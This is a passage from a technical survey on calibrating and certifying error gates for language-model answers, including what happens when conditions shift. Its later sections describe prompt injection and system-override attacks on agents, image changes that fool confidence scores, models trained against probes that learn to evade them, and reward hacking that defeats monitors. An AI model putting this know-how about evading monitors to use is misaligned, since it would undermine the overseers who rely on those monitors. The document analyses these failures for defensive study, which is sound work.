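Labels from the intended use are more useful than a larger number of labels from elsewhere. *Grounding Probes* compared 15,090 human-labelled answers and their source documents against 100,000 to 429,000 question-answering examples that had no documents and were graded by word overlap. The smaller set gave AUROCs 0.08 to 0.21 higher, although differences in layer and numerical precision may explain some of the gap.

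Varied training data helps if it includes tasks close to the intended one. Llama's probe scored 0.46 on short answers after training on 1,800 examples from nine data sets, but 0.26 after training on the same number from one other set of questions. Adding more examples helped less. In a smaller version of the test, using four times as many raised the score after training on several data sets from 0.36 to 0.40.

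Since sequence probability held up so well on short answers, a gate can fall back on it when a question looks unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off does this by measuring the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's hidden state and the training data. R is the share of training examples that lie closer than the new answer, so it runs from about 0 for very familiar answers to about 1 for very unfamiliar ones. The method ranks all answers by each score and takes a weighted average of the two ranks, with

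weight on sequence probability = R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1

and the rest of the weight on the probe. At R = 0.2, sequence probability gets 70% and the probe 30%. From R = 0.5 upwards, the probe has no influence. Even on answers that resemble the training data, its average weight is only about one eighth.

That small contribution was still useful. On Llama's short answers, the hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than the probe (0.63) or sequence probability (0.57). It scored 0.61 after training on nine other data sets and 0.57 under larger shifts, where it relied on sequence probability alone. On Gemma, the hybrid did slightly worse than sequence probability after training on nine other data sets (0.61 against 0.64).

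The method fails when the fallback is uninformative. On Llama's long answers, it scored 0.20 on familiar data and about zero elsewhere, while the probe alone scored 0.32 on familiar data. Agreement between samples isn't always a safe substitute. Campos and colleagues found that, on algorithm puzzles, a measure of agreement between Qwen3-Coder's hidden states predicted which problems the model would solve no better than chance (0.50), while the model's own probability that its programs were correct scored 0.88.

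Hybrid Back-Off also ranks each answer against the whole test set, which a live gate doesn't have. The gate would need to rank new answers against a stored sample. The resulting score would be a blend of ranks, not a probability of error, so setting its threshold would still require labelled answers.

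## Keeping the threshold valid after conditions change

Graded answers from the new conditions are the best basis for resetting a threshold, but they take time to collect. New questions without graded answers are available almost immediately, and a running gate may also get feedback on the answers it delivers. Both can help, but only after certain kinds of change.

### Reweighting old labels to match new questions

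Suppose a calibration set contains 800 textbook questions and 200 clinical notes, but half of the new traffic is clinical notes. Nobody needs to grade an answer to notice this. Weighted calibration corrects for it by giving each old example a weight:

weight = share of its kind in new traffic / share of its kind in the calibration set

Textbook questions get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and clinical notes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With invented figures for one threshold, the correction looks like this:

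| | Delivered | Wrong | Delivered, weighted | Wrong, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook questions | 600 | 12 | 375 | 7.5 |
| Clinical notes | 100 | 15 | 250 | 37.5 |
| Total | 700 | 27 | 625 | 45 |

The delivered error rate is 3.9% on the old mix but an estimated 7.2% on the new one. To meet a 5% target, the operator would have to tighten the threshold.

Reweighting works only if the mix of questions has changed and nothing else has, an assumption called covariate shift. If the new clinical notes are harder than the old ones, and 30% of the delivered answers to them are wrong instead of 15%, the true error rate is 13.2%. This may not be detectable from the unlabelled questions. The correct answers can also change while the questions stay the same, for example when a country elects a new prime minister. If a kind of question never appeared in the calibration set, there are no examples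 of it to reweight.

The operator also has to know the new mix of questions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, study the case where the kinds of question are familiar but their proportions are unknown. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new question belongs to each kind, then weight the calibration data accordingly. One version averages these estimates over a batch of new questions. Its guarantee applies to sets of candidate answers, and still holds when the classifier gets individual questions wrong if the estimated shares are right on average in every mix that might occur.

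Another version doesn't need to know the kinds. It keeps only the calibration examples most similar to the new case and gives the closest ones the most weight. It has no proof behind it, but Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with 100 different mixes of trivia and grade-school maths, aiming to flag a fixed share of the wrong answers. An ordinary threshold roughly met the target on average, but its results varied more from mix to mix than those of the weighted version.

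Flagging a fixed share of wrong answers doesn't fix the delivered error rate, however, because that rate still rises with the base error rate.

### Promising an error rate and a coverage together

A gate can meet an error target by withholding nearly every answer, but that is little use to a company that needs the system to answer most of its customers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a guarantee that limits the share of delivered answers that are wrong and also sets a minimum share of new questions that the system will answer.

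To check coverage, the operator runs the system on new, unlabelled questions and counts how many answers pass the threshold. To check the error rate, the operator reweights the old, labelled questions. The procedure certifies a threshold only if a lower bound on coverage and an upper bound on error both meet their targets, with an extra allowance for mistakes in the weights.

The amount of data needed depends on how ambitious the promise is. Let c be the promised coverage and s the gap between c and the highest coverage possible at the target error rate. Let k be how far the error rate of the riskiest answers exceeds the target near that limit. Then, roughly,

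labelled old questions needed ∝ c / (ks)²

unlabelled new questions needed ∝ c / s²

If 70% coverage is possible, promising 65% instead of 60% takes about four times as much data of both kinds.

These amounts assume that the weights are known or at least follow a simple pattern. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify every promise that could be kept, however much data it has. Their practical version therefore divides the questions into groups in advance and assumes that the weight is constant within each group. If the weight varies within a group, the error estimate can be biased in a way that the operator can't detect from unlabelled questions. In a synthetic test designed to exploit this, the procedure certified promises that were false.

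Estimating even these simple weights takes a lot of data. Across 1,024 synthetic settings, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 with known weights and in 8 with estimated weights. It did not violate its guarantee in either case. In one setting, reliable certification took about 16,000 examples with known weights and about a million with estimated ones, although the two procedures also differed in other ways. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact certified a threshold in every setting, but in 662 of them it violated its guarantee significantly more often than allowed.

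Liu and colleagues then tested a real change of source. The labelled questions came from SQuAD, based on Wikipedia passages, and the new ones from NewsQA, based on news articles. The procedure had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, at most 10% errors and at least 60% coverage. In 1,000 runs with each of two models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it never issued that guarantee.

The labels for the new questions suggest that the promise was impossible to keep in this case. The refusal alone isn't strong evidence of that, since the procedure also refused in nearly all of the synthetic settings. With a 10% error target, the highest coverage was an estimated 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even with a 20% target, DeepSeek reached only about 53%. The operator would have needed a better model, a better score or a weaker promise, since more data would not have helped. The face-value method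 certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the answers it delivered were wrong.

### Using a few new labels

An operator with labels from the new conditions can certify a new threshold on them and avoid the problem of weights, but getting enough labels is difficult. With the exact binomial test at 90% confidence, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 45 delivered answers with no errors, or 77 with one.

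Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *SHIFT-JEV*, which tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. Their error score came mainly from the option probabilities. With 60 to 350 answered calibration cases per threshold, they could certify a 5% target only if the observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%. In five of six runs, their full system certified no threshold for familiar inputs and so answered nothing.

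Thresholds could be certified at a 10% target and were tested on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs per model. The full system exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and in 6 of 27 with a 4-billion-parameter one. It chose a threshold for each input based on how unfamiliar the input looked, but choosing thresholds this way made almost no difference.

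Saeed and colleagues got better results with a cruder rule. They certified one threshold on familiar data and another on two data sets that stood in for future shifts, then applied the stricter threshold to every input. This rule exceeded the target in only 3 and 2 tests, but it reduced coverage on the larger model from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed the rule only after seeing the results, so it needs to be confirmed on new data. They also note that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data don't represent.

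After some shifts, no threshold is useful. On two data sets with long lists of options, even among the 5% of decisions the smaller model was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong. New labels would still be useful, because the operator would learn from them that the gate should withhold everything.

Unlabelled cases can help show when to collect labels. One of the alarms in *SHIFT-JEV* compares how often the model picked each option in its last 50 decisions with how often it usually does. It detected 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of correct options, which alarms based on confidence or embeddings missed. But those changes barely reduced accuracy in these tests, so this kind of alarm is a reason to check for errors, not evidence that they have increased.

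### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

If the operator soon learns whether each delivered answer was right, the gate can adjust its threshold continuously. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a simple way to do this for prediction sets. After a set misses the right answer, the next sets get larger, and after a set includes it, they can get smaller.

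For a gate that delivers answers above a confidence threshold, being more cautious means raising the threshold. The update is therefore

new threshold = old threshold + γ(e − a)

where e is 1 if the gate has just delivered a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, a is the target and γ is the step size. With a = 10% and γ = 0.01, each delivered error raises the threshold by 0.009, and every other outcome lowers it by 0.001. (For a threshold on an error score, where lower is stricter, the signs are reversed.) A withheld answer always has e = 0, so the rule needs labels only for delivered answers.

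Adding up the updates over T cases gives

share of cases with a delivered error = a + (final threshold − initial threshold) / (γT)

The threshold can't rise much above 1, because at that point the gate delivers nothing and so makes no errors. Over 10,000 cases with γ = 0.01, the share of errors can therefore exceed the target by at most about one percentage point, whatever the sequence of questions. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the original rule for safety analysis, likewise notes that the long-run result holds without assumptions about the data.

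The rule controls delivered errors as a share of all cases, not of delivered answers, and each withheld answer lowers the threshold slightly. Updating the threshold only after delivered answers would make the rule control the error rate among those answers, but a run of errors could then raise the threshold so high that the system delivers nothing, gets no more feedback and never lowers the threshold again.

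A threshold that meets its error target on average over the long run can still miss it for stretches of time. A small step size γ reacts slowly to a sudden change, while a large one makes the threshold jump around. The 2021 paper bounded how closely the rule follows the ideal setting, but the bound required knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) removed that requirement with a method that adapts as the size of the shift changes.

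### Fixed thresholds and a monitor that sees every label

Kotte tested gates on new data sets without recalibrating them. The 16 transfers took thresholds from news text to social media or Wikipedia, or from trivia to questions people had typed into Google. The fixed thresholds missed the 10% error target in 14 transfers. In the other two, they met it but withheld almost every answer. Base error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect gate would have had to withhold between 33% and 82% of answers to meet the target.

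The paper also reports that adaptive conformal inference missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers, whatever the step size. That result is weak evidence about the method, because the update has the wrong sign. Kotte's gate delivers an answer when its confidence is above the threshold, but the update lowers the threshold after the gate delivers a wrong answer and raises it after the gate withholds an answer. The main text, the appendix algorithm and a theorem about the "implemented update" all have this sign.

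A rule like that creates a feedback loop in which errors make the gate deliver more answers, which produces more errors, while withholding makes it withhold more. The results fit this pattern. Although all the new data were difficult, the gate withheld at most 10% of answers on eight transfers and at least 75% on five. The same doubt applies to the paper's favourable results for gradual shifts, where the share of configurations that missed the target fell from 60% to 4%.

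A second method in the paper is a monitor that sees the label of every case, including withheld ones. It stayed within the target error rate on all 16 transfers. For each possible threshold, the monitor tracks the error rate of all answers above that threshold so far and computes an upper bound on it that is valid at any time. It then uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target, or withholds every answer if there is none. On easier streams, where the target was achievable, it delivered 65% to 97% of answers.

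The monitor's guarantee applies to the average error rate above each fixed threshold since the start. If the first 1,000 answers above a threshold were right and all later ones were wrong, the average would stay below 10% for another 111 answers. The safety margin would stop the gate sooner, but the gate could still let through a long run of errors first.

### What feedback on delivered answers can't show

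Kotte argues that a gate that gets feedback only on delivered answers can't guarantee its delivered error rate under arbitrary shift. In the proof, an adversary chooses the questions. The gate gets feedback on an answer only after delivering it, so the adversary can make the first delivered answer wrong. The delivered error rate is then 100%, and the gate can rule this out only by never delivering an answer.

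But this argument also applies to a gate that receives every label. That gate must still decide before it receives the current label, so the adversary can make its first delivered answer wrong too. The proof therefore shows that no amount of feedback on past cases can keep the running error rate below the target at every moment if the next case can be anything.

Feedback on delivered answers alone still can't show whether the threshold could be lowered. Suppose a gate delivers answers with confidence above 0.9, and the operator wants to know whether it could also deliver those between 0.8 and 0.9. Their error rate might be 2% or 40%, and the feedback would look the same. The operator can estimate the rate by delivering some of them, but certifying a 10% target takes at least 22 answers. If the error rate is 40%, users would receive about nine wrong answers in a trial of that size.

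Auditing gives the same information without that harm. A reviewer grades 22 of the withheld answers, and the operator loosens the threshold only if the grades are good. If the operator audits a random 5% of withheld answers, each audited answer counts as 20 in the estimate, so a small number of reviews can cover the whole range of scores. Audits work when conditions change slowly enough for recent labels to remain relevant, but they don't defeat an adversary.

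A gate that defers to people, like the one in Saketos and colleagues' queue, gets labels only for the cases it withholds, so the operator needs to audit delivered answers.

### Learning a threshold from thumbs up and thumbs down

Some systems can't audit and must learn from users' reactions to the answers they deliver. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, an algorithm designed to limit the extra errors this causes. ExAUL treats each possible threshold as an arm in a bandit problem. For each question, it draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well, then uses the result to update the probability of drawing each one.

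ExAUL assigns a loss of 0 to a delivered right answer. With an error target a and a weight λ on errors, a delivered wrong answer has a loss of λ/(1 + λ) and an abstention has a loss of (1 + λa)/(1 + λ). For a stream of T questions, λ can be set to √T. With 10,000 questions and a 10% target, λ is 100, so the loss is 0.99 for a wrong answer and 0.11 for an abstention. Delivering an answer then has a lower expected loss than abstaining only if the chance of error is below 11%. This makes ExAUL stricter than its target requires, because the average error can meet the target even if some delivered answers are riskier.

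The algorithm can use one reaction to evaluate many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.7 gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have delivered the same wrong answer, so the algorithm assigns them all the same loss. If the gate withholds that answer, every threshold above 0.7 would have withheld it too, but the algorithm has no feedback on how thresholds of 0.7 or below would have done. An audit provides that missing feedback.

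Sharing feedback in this way greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold. With H thresholds, the bound on expected regret grows with √(TH ln H) for an ordinary bandit algorithm, but with √(T ln H) for ExAUL, as it would with full feedback. With 1,000 thresholds, ExAUL's bound is about 32 times smaller, ignoring constants.

Lee and colleagues prove that the number of delivered errors above the target grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions raises the limit on these excess errors only tenfold. The bound is consistent with the adversary argument because it allows early errors and limits only how fast the excess accumulates.

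ExAUL was tested with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The questions arrived in stable streams, streams that switched between data sets, simulated conversations and streams chosen by an adversary. In these settings, ExAUL reportedly kept the delivered error rate under control while still answering a competitive share of questions.

The algorithm relies on users reacting to every delivered answer, but most don't. A patient who asks about a drug interaction also usually can't tell whether the answer is wrong, and may give a fluent error a thumbs up. The algorithm would then lower its threshold for the errors that are hardest to notice.

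## Adversarial inputs and pressure from training and retries

Unlike a change in users' topics, attacks, training and retries can directly favor wrong answers that score as safe. An attacker can craft an input that makes the model err or hides the error. A developer can train a model to get low error scores. A system that retries until the gate accepts an answer gives wrong answers several chances to pass, even without an attacker or training on the error scores.

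### Probes built on ordinary runs and tested under attack

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tests whether probes trained on an agent's ordinary runs still detect wrong tool calls when the agent is under attack. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which tools can return hostile text. The three attack conditions were tool poisoning, system override and prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in data the agent reads.

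The table gives the AUROC of the probe, followed by that of the average entropy of the tool call's tokens.

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |

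Prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly affected the probe. System override lowered its AUROC on all three models, and on Qwen2.5-14B the probe did worse than guessing. Entropy stayed within 0.03 of its value on ordinary runs.

Bhandari and Lingthep compared the probe with entropy, token log-probability and agreement among four sampled calls on two ranking measures, across three models and four conditions, for a total of 72 comparisons. Only six were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all six came from Qwen2.5-14B under system override, so they amount to one finding. A second statistical method found differences in 22 of the 72. The data are also too noisy to treat the other comparisons as ties, since even the 0.18 gap on Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary runs was not significant in the main test.

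The design also put the probe at a disadvantage. It read the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written the call, while entropy measured the call itself. HARISSA's early readings were weaker than its late ones, and when Yeats and colleagues read the end of the call instead, on requests without an attack, their probes beat a similar baseline. The probe in this design read only the last layer, which did much worse than the middle layers in ProbeDrift's tests on unfamiliar data. The three models together had only 1,027 ordinary training records, mostly divided among separate probes for each step of a task.

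The early reading does have one advantage in that a probe on the prompt can score errors where the agent fails to make a required call. These errors occurred in 311 of 4,147 steps. The comparison leaves them out because entropy can't be computed for a call that doesn't exist.

The result is therefore good evidence against trusting this kind of probe under attack, and weaker evidence against probes in general. The attacks also targeted the agent, not the probe.

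### Attacks on the confidence score itself

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct threat, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that the model gives the same answer but with a misleading confidence score. They attacked output probabilities and the scores from two probes of the kinds that Kadavath and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell introduced, among other scores.

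None of the probes tested was both informative on ordinary images and robust under attack. Training a probe to resist the attack removed the information that had made it useful. A separate model that checked the answers was robust only while the attacker had no access to it. In many of the tests, the answers that a gate delivered under attack were less accurate on average than the full set of answers.

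The attacker in these experiments controls the image and has full access to the answering model, which is realistic for a model with public weights but less so for one behind a company's interface. The altered images did not work on other models. All the probes read fixed hidden states, so retraining the model might still produce a robust score. On long answers, the probes stayed above chance in two of the four models, and nobody yet knows why. The experiments don't cover text-only models.

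### Using an error score as a training reward

Models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. This is a risk of using a probe for false claims as a training signal, which is tempting because running the probe takes far less computation than checking facts.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Two monitoring probes find each factual claim and estimate how likely it is to be false. When they flag a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Separate reward probes score the retraction or correction, and the reward combines that score with ratings for legibility and staying on topic. As a safeguard, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original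 model during training, and the monitoring probes' scores are not used in the reward.

The whole system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only ten percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims on its own, and the rest came from flagging and correcting claims as it wrote. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches.

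The monitor still worked on the trained model, but imperfectly. Between 85% and 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of all false claims, so a gate that removed every flagged claim would leave about two fifths of the false ones. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, but Gemini had already marked out the claims there, so we can't tell from these figures whether training weakened the monitor.

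Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes more directly by using them to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections, reading either the original model or the trained one. The success rates were nearly the same, so the probes seem to rank corrections about as well after training as before. The result comes from one training run of 360 steps, and Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final grades. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

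Whether a monitor still works after training can depend on how its score was used in training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) studied monitors for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task. After training, the researchers ran 553 labelled responses through each model again. When the monitor's score had adjusted the reward, two of the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking responses. When the score had been a direct penalty in the training objective, the monitor used in training flagged none of the responses. The test used supplied text, so it doesn't show how well the monitors detect hacking in the trained models' own responses.

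Training can also make confidence unreliable in systems that don't use probes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that rewarding a model's own confidence can make that confidence "increasingly detached from correctness". Even rewarding only right answers can cause overconfidence, as the earlier comparison of gates with abstention training showed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes this to the objective, which a model can maximize by putting all its probability on one successful answer.

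### Retrying until the gate accepts

Take the gate from the opening example, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the model always gets 80% of questions right and always gets the other 20% wrong, and the system tries again whenever the gate rejects an answer. If the gate's verdict is independent each time, a right answer has passed within n tries with probability 1 − 0.1ⁿ and a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. So

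delivered error rate = 0.2(1 − 0.7ⁿ) / [0.2(1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.8(1 − 0.1ⁿ)]

| Tries allowed | Coverage | Delivered error rate | Share wrong among answers accepted on the last try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 11.4% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 14.1% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 16.0% | 96.6% |

Allowing four tries more than doubles the delivered error rate, even though the model and the gate stay the same. By the third try, 99% of the right answers have already passed the gate, so most of the remaining answers are wrong. With unlimited tries, the error rate returns to 20%, the same as with no gate.

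The last column shows whether another try is worthwhile. By the cost rule, an extra try helps only if the fraction of wrong answers among those it adds is below c/C. If withholding an answer is a tenth as bad as delivering a wrong one, that limit is 10%, and the first try is below it while the second is far above.

This example is deliberately pessimistic about the model, because a new attempt never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analysed a single question that the model gets right with probability π on each attempt. If the gate passes a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, the accuracy of the first accepted answer is

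Tπ / [Tπ + F(1 − π)]

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. If every question had an 80% chance of success on each attempt, the delivered error rate would stay at 7.7%, and four tries would raise coverage to 99.8%. Both examples start with the same model accuracy and the same gate, but retries are very useful when the errors are spread over all questions and harmful when they are concentrated in a few.

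Real tasks are often closer to the harmful case. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program against a more thorough set. Most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, which left mostly hard ones for later attempts, so the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was zero.

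The gate's verdicts aren't independent in practice either. If a probe gives every attempt at a question the same score, retries change nothing. The example gate stays at 78% coverage and 7.7% error, with the same blind spots. If the verdicts vary, more wrong answers get through over time. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found many such blind spots in eight language models judging maths answers. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers.

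Designers should therefore choose the threshold and the number of tries together. When an agent had only one attempt at each of a set of software bugs, a filter lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting good fixes. Iyengar's method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. If a stricter threshold for the example gate passed 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, four independent tries would give 82% coverage and a delivered error rate of 4.5%, both better than the original gate with one try.

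A pilot with one or two tries is a poor guide to accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that two scores can give the same accuracy after a few tries and different accuracy after many. This is because accuracy with many retries and a strict threshold depends on how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers among the few it ranks highest. An ordinary AUROC gives those answers no special weight.

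Replacing the model changes the calculation too. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to be accepted when they came from stronger models, with acceptance rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true, as an example shows in which all correct programs pass. If a weak model gets 20% of tasks right and 10% of its wrong programs pass, 29% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 90% right and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 3.3%. But the gate stops a smaller share of the strong model's errors, so an estimate of that share made with the weak model no longer applies.

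### Defences and their limits

The most direct protection against training pressure is to keep a separate probe that is not used to train the model, along with the labelled examples needed to fit a new one. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, linear probes fitted after training still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training. The models in that paper were trained with continuously updated probes, and neither harmfulness nor dishonesty is the same as a wrong answer. A held-out probe stops being independent if developers repeatedly use its score to choose which version of a model to release.

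Combining different kinds of signals helps when they fail on different answers. Suppose a second gate also passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the system delivers only answers that both gates accept. The delivered error rate falls from 7.7% to 2.7%, with coverage of 67%, if the gates' mistakes are independent, but nothing improves if they make the same mistakes. In *Grounding Probes*, adding a detector that reads the text raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.924 over six answering models, but the paper did not test the combination under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that combining several scores from the same model did not prevent the collapse. Entropy stayed steady in the AgentDojo tests, so it is a good signal to combine with a probe there, though an attacker who knew about both could target both.

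Adding more checks of the same kind may help little. In Iyengar's data, replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong maths answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed overall success. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

A cap on retries limits the selection effect, but the builder also has to calibrate the whole loop, because a threshold certified on first attempts doesn't cover answers that pass on later attempts. The calibration questions should go through the same capped retry loop, and the grader should mark the final outputs. This also applies to cascades, since each stronger model gives the question another chance to pass a gate.

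The same caution applies to systems that check and rewrite answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes one that compares claims with cardiology guidelines. The answer could still contain errors after it had stopped changing, and the rewriting sometimes altered correct claims. However, accepted claims on which the judges had disagreed were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen ones, which makes them good cases to send to a person.

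Sending suspected attacks to a person is harder because a detector may react to harmless inputs that look like attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that such probes can do well in standard tests by tracking how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. Training on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless look-alikes removed most of the probes' reliance on these cues in familiar applications. In new applications, this training still reduced false alarms, but the number of attacks caught depended on the model and the threshold. Each remaining false alarm takes a reviewer's time, and a burst of them could fill the queue. This is another reason for the system to refuse rather than deliver its answer when no reviewer is free.

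Detecting an attack is also different from detecting an error. An agent can read a malicious instruction and ignore it, or take a wrong action with no attacker involved. An adversarial test set for an error gate therefore needs labels showing whether each action was right, as in the AgentDojo study, not just whether an attack was present. It should also include attacks on the gate itself, which neither that study nor the one on injection probes tried. A gate that passes such a test may still fail against attacks its builders did not think of.
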